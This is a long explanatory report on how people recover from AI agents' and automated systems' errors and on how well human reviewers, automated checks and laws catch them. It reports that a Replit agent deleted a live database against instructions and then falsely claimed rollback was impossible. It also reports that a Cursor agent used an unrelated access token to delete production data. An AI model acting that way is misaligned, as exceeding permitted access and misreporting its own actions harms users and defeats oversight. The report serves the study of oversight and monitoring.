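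STRATUS ran on simulated services with models from 2024, and newer models may need fewer attempts. Evidence from live systems is still scarce. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review published in November, found that evidence for rollback and similar practices in agent applications comes mainly from code repositories and testbeds. It found only one study of agent applications in live use.

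### Replit: wrong advice about recovery

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, a coding platform. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, even though he had told it to make no changes. The agent then told him that rollback would not work.

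In a post dated 18 July, which LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that the agent had called a rollback impossible and claimed to have destroyed every version of the database, but "the rollback did work". Replit's guide, quoted by The Stack, described a rollback feature that covered database changes. The main obstacle to recovery in this case was the agent's false account of the rollback system.

Lemkin told Fortune that he would have challenged the agent if he had known better how such systems behave. An organisation can't rely on every user to do that, so it should keep recovery instructions outside the agent and have people check the backup system itself before they accept that data is gone. According to the guide, a rollback discards everything done after the chosen point, including people's own edits.

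Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded that the company had begun automatically separating development databases from live ones. According to NDTV, he added that users could restore a backup with one click if the agent made a mistake.

### PocketOS: backups that the customer could not reach

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings. On 24 April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a test version of that software when it ran into a problem with a password or access key. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume holding the live database at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider.

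Crane, the founder, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took nine seconds. Railway stored the volume's backups in the same volume, so the deletion erased them too, and the newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

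Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains what Crane couldn't see. Customers who deleted a volume through the company's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion sent by software took effect immediately and made the backups look unavailable. However, Railway kept separate disaster backups at another site, and it recovered the database.

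The 30-hour figure that news reports often give for this disruption is only the time that had passed when Crane published his account. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that he announced the recovery on Sunday, about two days after the deletion. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team had restored the data within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane.

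The restoration was therefore quick, and most of the two days passed before the right people started on it. A test that timed only the restoration would have recorded half an hour. By Sunday, PocketOS also had two days of rebuilt and new bookings in its temporary database, and simply replacing that database with Friday's would have erased them.

Another customer had lost a volume in the same way on 13 April. A Railway employee replied in the support forum thread *Postgress volume lost* that such deletions were immediate and permanent. That answer matched the company's documentation, but the PocketOS recovery shows that it wasn't always true. Recovery may depend on whether the request reaches someone who knows about the disaster copies and can use them.

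Railway now delays deletions sent by software for 48 hours too, and it also delays the deletion of the backups.

### DataTalks.Club: a restore test every night

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses on data and programming. He manages its servers with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud systems according to a file listing what exists. On 26 February 2026 he was working from a new laptop without that file, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, created duplicates of systems he already had. While the agent was removing the duplicates, he gave it an archive containing the old file. The agent started using that file and then used Terraform to delete everything listed in it, including the live database with two and a half years of students' work.

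Grigorev saw the command and let it run because he thought it covered only the duplicates. He wasn't worried at first, since his provider, Amazon Web Services (AWS), made a backup every night. But deleting the database had also deleted its backups. According to his account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, the deletion happened at about 11 p.m., and by half past midnight AWS had found a copy he couldn't see. The database was back at about 10 p.m. the next day, with 1,943,200 rows in its table of answers. He had to pay for a higher level of support to get a quick reply.

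Grigorev has since set up a restore test that runs every night. About an hour after the regular backup, a program builds a new database from it, which takes 20 to 30 minutes. A second program runs a simple query to check that the database works. The system then switches the copy off and keeps it until the next one is ready, so he always has a recent replacement. He also exports backups to separate storage that Terraform does not manage.

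This test would reveal a backup that can't be restored, but a restored database may still have the wrong contents. In *Postgres backup restore creates volume that never attaches, then is garbage-collected*, mycal2 describes repeated attempts to restore a database at Railway. The company eventually found that the records had disappeared before it made the oldest backup, so every backup contained an empty database. Railway had to rebuild the records from the deleted data. A nightly test could catch such a loss by comparing the number of rows with the previous night's and looking up a few known records.

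An agent with broad enough access to Grigorev's AWS account could still reach both the database and the separate exports. In Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he says he still keeps development and live systems in one account because he works alone and wants to avoid the extra effort.

### When governments reverse decisions about people

All three companies got their data back within days, but governments have taken years to reverse large numbers of wrong decisions about people. Two of the best-documented cases, in Michigan and Australia, involved fairly simple automation with fixed rules, not AI that learns from data.

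Michigan introduced a system called MiDAS in October 2013 to handle unemployment benefits. It compared what claimants and employers had reported and sent questionnaires to people whose records did not match, sometimes to online accounts they no longer used. If someone did not answer in time, the system could issue a finding of fraud against them. The state then demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and it could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

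The state's unemployment agency later reviewed about 62,800 fraud findings made before late 2015 and overturned about 44,000 of them. It overturned 85% of the roughly 40,200 that the software had made alone, and 44% of the roughly 22,600 that involved staff. The cases involving staff may have differed in other ways, but with 44% overturned, staff involvement was far from enough to prevent errors.

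The agency finished the review in August 2017 and refunded about $21 million. By then some of the people accused had gone bankrupt. A lawsuit over the further harm ended in a $20 million settlement, which a court approved in January 2024, more than ten years after MiDAS began.

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019. It took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. If someone was out of work and received benefits for half the year, then earned A$26,000 in the other half, the calculation gave them an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when they had earned nothing. They then appeared to owe money for benefits they had been entitled to. Many people had to find old payslips to prove otherwise.

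In June 2021 the Federal Court of Australia approved a settlement of a class action over the scheme. The judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million of it from about 381,000. The government cancelled the debts and refunded the money, and the settlement added A$112 million in compensation. To cancel and refund the debts, officials had to work out which ones relied on averaged income, which would have been much harder without a record of how the government had calculated each debt.

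Someone who paid in 2016 got a refund about four years later. The refund could not undo any loans they had taken out or bills they had missed in the meantime. A royal commission, which reported in July 2023, heard from the mothers of two young men who had taken their own lives after receiving debt notices. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

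## Do human reviewers catch wrong decisions?

Michigan made thousands of wrong fraud findings even with staff involved, and the wholesaler's approver passed the Northgate payment in nine seconds. In experiments, programmers, doctors and recruiters who reviewed an AI system's output also often let its errors through, although the share they missed varied widely with the task and the information they had.

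A person can approve a decision before it takes effect, review it when somebody appeals, or audit it later as part of a sample. Approval can stop a wrong payment, but the approver has to look at many correct payments to find each wrong one. An appeal brings the reviewer a case that somebody already doubts, often with new evidence, but only if the person affected notices the error and complains. An audit of a random sample usually comes too late to help the people affected, but it can show how many errors remain among decisions that nobody questioned.

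In each case the reviewer needs evidence, time, competence, the authority to change the outcome, and no penalty for using it. The evidence must include more than the AI's answer, such as the tax number on Northgate's invoice. Competence includes knowing how the system tends to fail, such as by confusing suppliers with similar names. A clerk is subtly penalised for doubting a payment if rejecting it takes a written paragraph and approving it takes a click, or if the manager counts invoices cleared per hour. Courts look at similar points when they decide whether a human review was more than a formality.

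### What an override rate leaves out

Companies often measure review by the override rate, the share of the AI's decisions that reviewers change, but this doesn't measure whether reviewers catch the wrong decisions. Suppose the wholesaler's approver sees 400 payments a month, of which four are wrong. A careful approver who rejects exactly those four has an override rate of 1%, and so does a bored one who rejects four at random and almost certainly misses every error. A rise to 5% would also be hard to interpret, because the agent might have got worse or the approver might have started checking the payments.

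A better measure of harm from the AI's advice compares a person's judgment before and after seeing it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology software, uses one such measure from an earlier review. It is the share of cases in which someone's first judgment was right but they abandoned it after seeing the system's wrong output. The wholesaler could calculate this share only if it recorded the approver's own choice of supplier before showing them the agent's.

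### Appeals in US health insurance

Successful appeals are just as easy to misread. Under Medicare Advantage, the US government pays private insurers to cover mostly older people, and many treatments need the insurer's permission first. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from the health policy research group KFF, reports that insurers refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed refusals.

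Only 11.5% of refusals were appealed, and about four in five of those appeals succeeded, so successful appeals make up about 9% of all refusals. The error rate across all refusals could be anywhere from about 9%, if every unappealed refusal was right, to about 98%, if every one was wrong. This range counts every successful appeal as an error, but some appeals succeed because a doctor sends a missing document.

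A random sample can narrow that range. The inspector general of the US health department had experts examine 250 refusals from one week in June 2019, and estimated that 13% of refusals met Medicare's coverage rules (HHS OIG, *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, 2022). The office's earlier work found that insurers reversed about 75% of the refusals that were appealed in 2014–16. The years differ and the 75% includes refusals to pay for care already given, but most of the gap probably arises because people appeal the cases they expect to win.

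Insurers may also reverse a refusal because they could lose at the next stage of review. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* explains that losing there harms the plan's public quality rating.

Very high reversal rates still deserve attention. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers requests for short stays in nursing facilities in June 2024. Patients appealed 18% of refusals and won 95% of those appeals, so insurers reversed at least 17% of all refusals. Among appealed refusals by one contractor, naviHealth, the reversal rate was 97%.

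KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives 2025 reversal rates of 67% in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid plans for people on low incomes, and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. These rates come from figures the largest insurers posted themselves, so the lower Medicare Advantage rate isn't evidence of a fall since 2024. None of the figures separates refusals made by AI from those made by people.

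### Testing reviewers with known errors

A seeded-error test places known wrong decisions among real or realistic ones and counts how many the reviewers catch. The wholesaler could take 50 old invoices, attach each to the wrong supplier and add them to the approver's queue. The payment program would hold these 50 even if the approver accepted them. Because the wholesaler knows which decisions are wrong, it can tell whether an approver who rarely reports errors is attentive but has few to find, or isn't checking.

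If the approver catches 40 of the 50 errors, the rate is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 67% to 89%. The interval is much wider for a single kind of error because there are fewer cases. If ten of the invoices involve near-identical names and the approver catches eight, it runs from 49% to 94%. The test also has to count correct payments that the approver rejects, since someone who rejected everything would catch all 50 errors.

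If the test puts an error in every fifth invoice, the approver may become more alert than on an ordinary day. A lower error rate is more realistic but takes longer to test. If the wholesaler seeds only one invoice in a hundred, it needs 5,000 approvals to reach 50 errors, which takes more than a year at 400 a month. It could tell approvers that tests happen without saying when, and use the results to improve the screen before blaming anyone.

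The catch rate also helps to interpret an audit. Suppose an audit finds that 1% of approved payments went to the wrong supplier. If approvers catch 80% of errors, the agent was getting nearly 5% of matches wrong before review. If they catch 14%, the agent was getting only about 1.2% wrong, and review was preventing few of those errors.

### Anthropic's test of permission prompts

The largest recent test of this kind involved Claude Code. Users could approve each command themselves or switch on "auto mode", in which a language model checks the agent's actions and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) compares the two.

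A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the automated check. The table combines the published counts and fills in the remaining cells by subtraction.

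| | Tester approved | Tester stopped it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked it | 800 | 137 | 937 (89%) |
| Check allowed it | 110 | 6 | 116 (11%) |
| Total | 910 (86.4%) | 143 (13.6%) | 1,053 |

Using the testers and the check together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed the same.

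In ordinary use, people approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Like any override rate, this figure doesn't show whether people catch wrong decisions, because most of the commands were probably safe. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, which suggests that they read plans more closely than permission prompts. But a rejection may only mean that the user preferred another approach, so it doesn't show that people are good at finding dangerous steps.

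Many users had also avoided the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

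The experiment has limits too. The testers had no project of their own at risk, so they may have read less carefully than a developer whose customer database was at stake. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people rather than tracking the same people as they tired. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic published the results to justify a change to its own product. It doesn't report how many safe commands the check blocked in this experiment, and without that figure, the share of dangerous commands it caught doesn't show how well it tells dangerous commands from safe ones.

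None of this easily explains a gap of 75 percentage points. Even if developers working on their own projects caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would catch only 54%. The exact figures may not apply to other work, but the study is good evidence that a long run of small approvals offers weak protection.

An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports worse results for the check. On 10,000 real actions by the company's staff, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. But it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In the post, Anthropic warns that auto mode is not a "drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

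### Doctors and wrong advice

Psychologists call it automation bias when people rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

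| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. The middle column includes any help from correct suggestions, so the drop doesn't show how much worse people did than they would have alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulation with 223 health professionals that did have a baseline. Correct advice made an accurate decision much more likely, while wrong advice lowered accuracy below the baseline.

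Reviewers trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. All had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three cases. That group scored 14 percentage points lower than the other half, after statistical adjustment. The score covers all six cases, so if the errors did not affect the other three, scores on the faulty ones were about 28 points lower.

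These experiments included many more AI errors than a good system would make. A trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) used a real model, which was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 AI-assisted observations. Adopting the model's mistake made pathologists less accurate in 12 observations, or 0.2% of the total. That is about one in ten of the model's errors, far fewer than the mammogram results would suggest. Some of the 120 were presumably difficult slides that the pathologists would have misread anyway.

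Showing reviewers the AI's reasons may not help much. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of medical second opinions, cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. *Cognitive reshaping* adds that people defer more when an answer is harder to check. Adding the agent's phrase "name and trade match" to the wholesaler's approval screen might therefore make the wrong payment look more convincing but no easier to check.

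Warning reviewers about a specific case can also help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors assessed six cases with ChatGPT's advice, half of it deliberately wrong. Some also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of its advice on each case, based on accuracy ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the doctors without these cues (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't show which cue helped, and the traffic light would mislead doctors whenever the other models shared ChatGPT's mistake.

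### Recruiters and lenders

Human review is often meant to prevent discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission tested whether it does, using 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done.

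Some professionals decided alone. Others saw grades from a "generic" AI, which favoured men and Germans, or from a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality. The researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were just as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Those who decided without AI favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italian applicants, and the fair AI did not remove bias over nationality.

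Yet the professionals often overrode the AI. Even when it graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following either AI. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take an algorithm's advice. Frequent overrides don't guarantee good oversight, since these reviewers rejected much useful advice and their choices still reflected the AI's bias.

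In follow-up interviews, 13 participants said they would put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. The stakes in the experiment were only a few euros, but employers can provide both the guidance and the feedback.

In another hiring experiment, summarised in *BiasLab* (2026), people deferred to AI much more. Those who received recommendations from a racially biased AI chose its favoured candidates up to 90% of the time, while people without AI chose candidates from different groups at equal rates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for their decisions. An employer therefore can't rely on another experiment to tell how often its own reviewers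 will catch wrong decisions, and has to test them.

### People or automated checks?

One argument for human approval is that a person may know things that no software has access to. The wholesaler's buyer might remember that Northgate Millwork Inc. delivered doors last week. Anthropic's check has trouble with this kind of context. In most of the misses its engineers examined, the check identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as authorised by the user. For example, a request to tidy up proposed code doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's history.

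That knowledge helps only if the person uses it, and the testers stopped six of the 116 commands that the check allowed. This is weaker evidence about people working on their own systems, because the testers had no special knowledge of the project. Human approval also gives the organisation someone who is accountable for the decision. But an approver who has as little information as the wholesaler's approver can end up being blamed for the system's error.

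Automated checks are useful because they examine the five-hundredth action as thoroughly as the first, and a company can test them on thousands of past cases before relying on them. Some, such as a comparison of tax numbers, need no AI. Checks also leave people more time for difficult cases. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous, and a check misses 17% of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocks 0.4% of the safe ones. It would block about 480 actions, few enough for a person to read.

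The same check would let 17 dangerous actions through. An automated check can also repeat one mistake across every case of the same kind, and a check built on a language model may miss the same errors as the agent, even if it comes from another company. Someone therefore has to plant errors among the cases it checks too, and audit a random sample of the actions it allows. With those safeguards, the evidence favours automated checks over human approval for routine actions, but it doesn't support removing people from decisions that are rare, serious or hard to reverse.

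### Giving reviewers a manageable job

Shi and DiFranzo argue that people should focus their attention before consequential changes that are hard to reverse, where uncertainty is high, or where the action affects people other than the user. They warn that constant requests for approval tire people and make their consent superficial. Of the 63 public sources they examined, only six clearly showed where an agent stops for a check.

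The wholesaler sends every payment above $10,000 to its approver, who spends three minutes on each of 400 payments a month, or 20 hours in total. It could instead use automatic checks for payments to familiar suppliers with unchanged bank details. The approver would then see only first payments, payments to changed accounts, and payments to suppliers the wholesaler hasn't paid in the past year. If that leaves 40 payments a month, the approver could spend half an hour on each in the same 20 hours. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a wrong payment costs.

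Each of these reviews can cover more than one click. The approver could look at the invoice, the supplier's history and the proposed change of bank account together, much as a programmer reads a whole plan. Putting 200 unrelated payments behind a single "approve all" button would also reduce prompts, but it would make the review worse.

For the riskiest payments, the approver could choose the supplier from the original invoice before seeing the agent's choice. If the two differ, someone has to investigate. Choosing first keeps the agent from influencing the approver's initial judgment, although the approver may still abandon a correct answer after seeing the agent's. *AI Consilium* reports that in a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion first or second. Neither arrangement clearly beat the AI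 working alone. Choosing first takes longer, so the wholesaler might reserve it for large first payments and a random sample of the rest.

Even a well-designed review fails if too many cases arrive. The drop after 50 prompts in Anthropic's study doesn't establish a safe limit for invoices, and *Stuck on Suggestions* describes the evidence on time pressure as mixed. The wholesaler can find its own limit by seeding errors at different times of day and at different points in the queue. If approvers catch far fewer errors after their thirtieth payment, the wholesaler can cap each session at 30 and bring in a second person. Payments above the cap should wait until someone has time to review them, because releasing them automatically would remove the review on the busiest days.

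## What do law and standards require, and from when?

The main laws on automated decisions would not have covered the Northgate payment, because they mostly protect individuals who apply for jobs, loans or benefits, not companies waiting to be paid. But suppose the wholesaler also has a German branch that uses AI software to rank job applicants. The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes most such software as high-risk, along with many systems used in education, law enforcement, migration, courts and access to essential services. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, also applies because the software processes personal data.

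The table lists the main duties by property. "Stand-alone" systems are those the AI Act lists by use, such as recruitment software. The others are part of products that have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. A "controller" is the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data.

| Property | Duty | Who bears it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Build automatic logging into high-risk systems (AI Act, Article 12) | Provider | 2 December 2027 if stand-alone, 2 August 2028 in regulated products |
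| Provenance | Keep those logs for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26) | Provider and deployer, for the logs each controls | Same dates |
| Provenance | Keep data from automated hiring systems for four years (California) | Employer | 1 October 2025 |
| Confidence | Test and declare accuracy (Articles 13 and 15) | Provider | Same dates as Article 12 |
| Reviewability | Design the system so that people can oversee it (Article 14) | Provider | Same dates as Article 12 |
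| Reviewability | Assign competent people with authority (Article 26) | Deployer | Same dates as Article 12 |
| Reviewability | Explain the AI's role in a decision (Article 86) | Deployer | 2 August 2026 on paper |
| Reviewability | Limit solely automated decisions and offer human intervention (GDPR, Article 22) | Controller | 25 May 2018 |
| Reviewability | Offer human intervention in significant automated decisions (UK) | Controller | 5 February 2026, in its current form |
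| Reviewability | Give specific reasons for refusing credit (US) | Lender | Already in force |
| Reviewability | Give notice, access and an opt-out or appeal (California) | Business | 1 January 2027 |
| Reviewability | Explain adverse decisions and offer human review (Colorado) | Deployer | 1 January 2027 |
| Reversibility | Let people override or reverse an output and stop the system (Article 14) | Provider | Same dates as Article 12 |

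### Why the AI Act's main duties start late

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for regulated products, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which took effect in July 2026, moved them to the dates in the table. It attributes the extra cost of complying on the old timetable mainly to delays in technical standards and in national arrangements for supervising and assessing AI systems.

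For systems already on the market by then, the high-risk rules will apply to operators only if the design changes significantly after that date. If the German branch's software is on sale in November 2027 and its design stays much the same, the branch might never have to meet these duties. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030.

The regulation did not postpone Article 86, the right to an explanation, so that right has formally applied since 2 August 2026. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. The exemption for older systems also seems to cover the whole Act, not just the postponed chapter. An organisation could raise both points against a rejected applicant who invoked Article 86 today.

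### Logs without decision records

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, sets out the duties as they now stand. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. These events must be relevant to spotting risks or substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, or to the deployer's monitoring in use.

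None of the three purposes is to explain a particular decision. A log of the ranking software's version, running times, errors and changes in accuracy could largely meet all three, but it would not show which details of an application the software used or what the recruiter saw before rejecting someone.

The Act sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. Their logs must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. They need not record the match score, the threshold or the number of candidates the search returned. In a Florida case, police arrested Robert Dillon after a "93% match". A log with only the required items would have left out most of what a reviewer needed to judge that figure.

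Six months is also a short time to keep a log. An applicant who learns after eight months that the software misread her qualifications may find that the log is gone, unless another law or the system's purpose required the branch to keep it longer. The provider must keep its technical documentation available for ten years after the system goes on the market, so an investigator could have a full description of how the software was meant to work but no record of how it handled her application.

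Organisations must keep only the logs under their control, which may not cover all the relevant logs when a recruitment tool runs on another company's model. Article 25 partly addresses this by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. That could include snapshot names and notice of model changes, but the Act does not list them. Regulators can demand the logs from a provider, while the person affected has a right to an explanation but not to the logs.

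Providers and deployers that fail to meet their duties, including the duty to keep logs, can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small mid-caps, which are companies somewhat larger than small ones, the limit is the lower figure. This fine does not apply to Article 86, so any penalty for refusing an explanation depends on national rules.

### What the logging standards add

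Two standards are meant to fill in the detail. The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 supplies the technical foundation, and the European standard prEN 18229-1 connects it to the AI Act (Smith, 2026, *Two standards, one architecture*). Companies don't have to follow either, but once the EU cites a European standard in its Official Journal, a system that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

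Neither text was final in June 2026, and the later evidence does not show that either has been published. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body, gives the international text a 2026 number but still lists the German version as a final draft. The European text went out for comment on 28 May 2026. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, which comprises that draft and its catalogue entry, gives a planned publication date of 30 May 2027. If that date holds, providers will have about six months before the first high-risk duties begin.

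VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, describes an earlier draft of the international standard. Routine operation, automated monitoring and human intervention would each trigger log entries. When something fails, the log would record the error, any retries or fallback, whether the system alerted a person, and how it recovered. This detail makes the draft much more useful than Article 12 alone, especially for agents that continue after an error. But it sets no fixed format, so logs from two suppliers could be hard to combine.

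The European draft reveals more about what regulators expect of a log. It defines traceability, for the purposes of Article 12, as the ability to reconstruct how the system was functioning well enough to verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The ranking software could meet both conditions and still reject the best applicant because it had misread her CV.

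Two details in the draft would help with individual decisions. An "event" includes an expected change that did not happen, such as a required approval that never arrived. If a possible harm is irreversible, the provider must also make sure logs last until someone can identify and attribute the harm. This retention rule is better than a flat six months, but it could change because the draft is still out for comment.

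A required field may still hold nothing useful. Some entries in the Digital Services Act's database of moderation decisions are blank or evasive. California's hiring rules come closer to keeping evidence about a particular applicant, because employers must keep data from automated hiring systems for four years, but they don't specify a complete decision record either.

### Accuracy figures without calibration

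Article 15 of the AI Act requires the system to maintain an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout its life. The provider must declare that level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe circumstances that could affect accuracy and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups. Providers must also test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they set in advance.

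None of these provisions mentions calibration. The instructions must include, "where applicable", information that helps the deployer interpret the output. A regulator could reasonably read this as requiring an explanation of what a score means, but the wording is general and the Act leaves the choice of measures largely to providers. Under the Act, the European Commission is to encourage better benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy.

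American bank regulators went further in 2011 with guidance known as SR 11-7, which told banks to compare a model's outputs with actual outcomes, as well as check its design and monitor it in use. For a model that estimates the chance of default, the comparison with outcomes amounts to a check on calibration. The regulators also told banks to examine cases in which staff overrode a model. If overrides are frequent or consistently improve the results, the model probably needs work.

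In April 2026 the regulators replaced SR 11-7 with revised guidance that excludes generative AI and AI agents. A bank's general duties still require it to manage the risks of an agent. But the most developed official guidance on checking a model's estimates against outcomes doesn't cover generative AI and agents, whose stated confidence is the hardest to trust.

### When is a person really involved?

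Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

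Whether Article 22 applies therefore depends largely on the meaning of "solely". In guidelines endorsed in 2018, European data protection authorities took the position that a manager's click is not enough to make a decision human. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Without these requirements, any company could avoid Article 22 by having a manager click a button.

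The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the idea to ride-hailing companies in April 2023. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud and argued that its staff had made the decisions. The court found that the staff's role was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge they had. In a parallel case, the court also treated some of Ola's automated processing as decisions under Article 22, including drivers' fraud scores and deductions from their earnings.

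Under these rulings, a company that claims a person made the decision may have to prove what that person knew, saw and could change. A record like the wholesaler's, which shows nine seconds between opening and approving and no attachment opened, would count heavily against the company. A record of the same approval with only a name and a time might not help much either.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a woman on how likely she was to meet her payments, and a lender had refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. Under that argument, the applicant could not have got an explanation from either company, because SCHUFA would not be the decision-maker and the lender would not have the information needed to explain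 the score.

The judgment does not define "strongly". The term clearly applies if a lender refuses nearly everyone below a certain score, but it is harder to apply if the score is one of five things a loan officer considers. By the same reasoning, the provider of the German branch's ranking software might be making decisions under Article 22 if recruiters read only the top ten applications. A change in how recruiters work could therefore bring the provider under Article 22, or take it out, even if the software stayed the same.

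Regulation 2026/1744 did not change Article 22. A separate proposal that the European Commission published in November 2025 would reword it, partly to clarify that a company may rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead.

The UK has already changed its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows most significant decisions to be fully automated, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must still tell people about the decision and let them respond, get human intervention and contest it. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

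California's definition is more concrete. Its privacy regulator's rules apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making about things like jobs, loans, housing, education or healthcare. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The wholesaler's approver would probably not meet the second condition.

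Businesses covered by the California rules must generally let people opt out, with one exception for businesses that offer an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. A company can therefore either review every decision properly or review only those that people challenge. The second option costs less, but errors remain when nobody complains.

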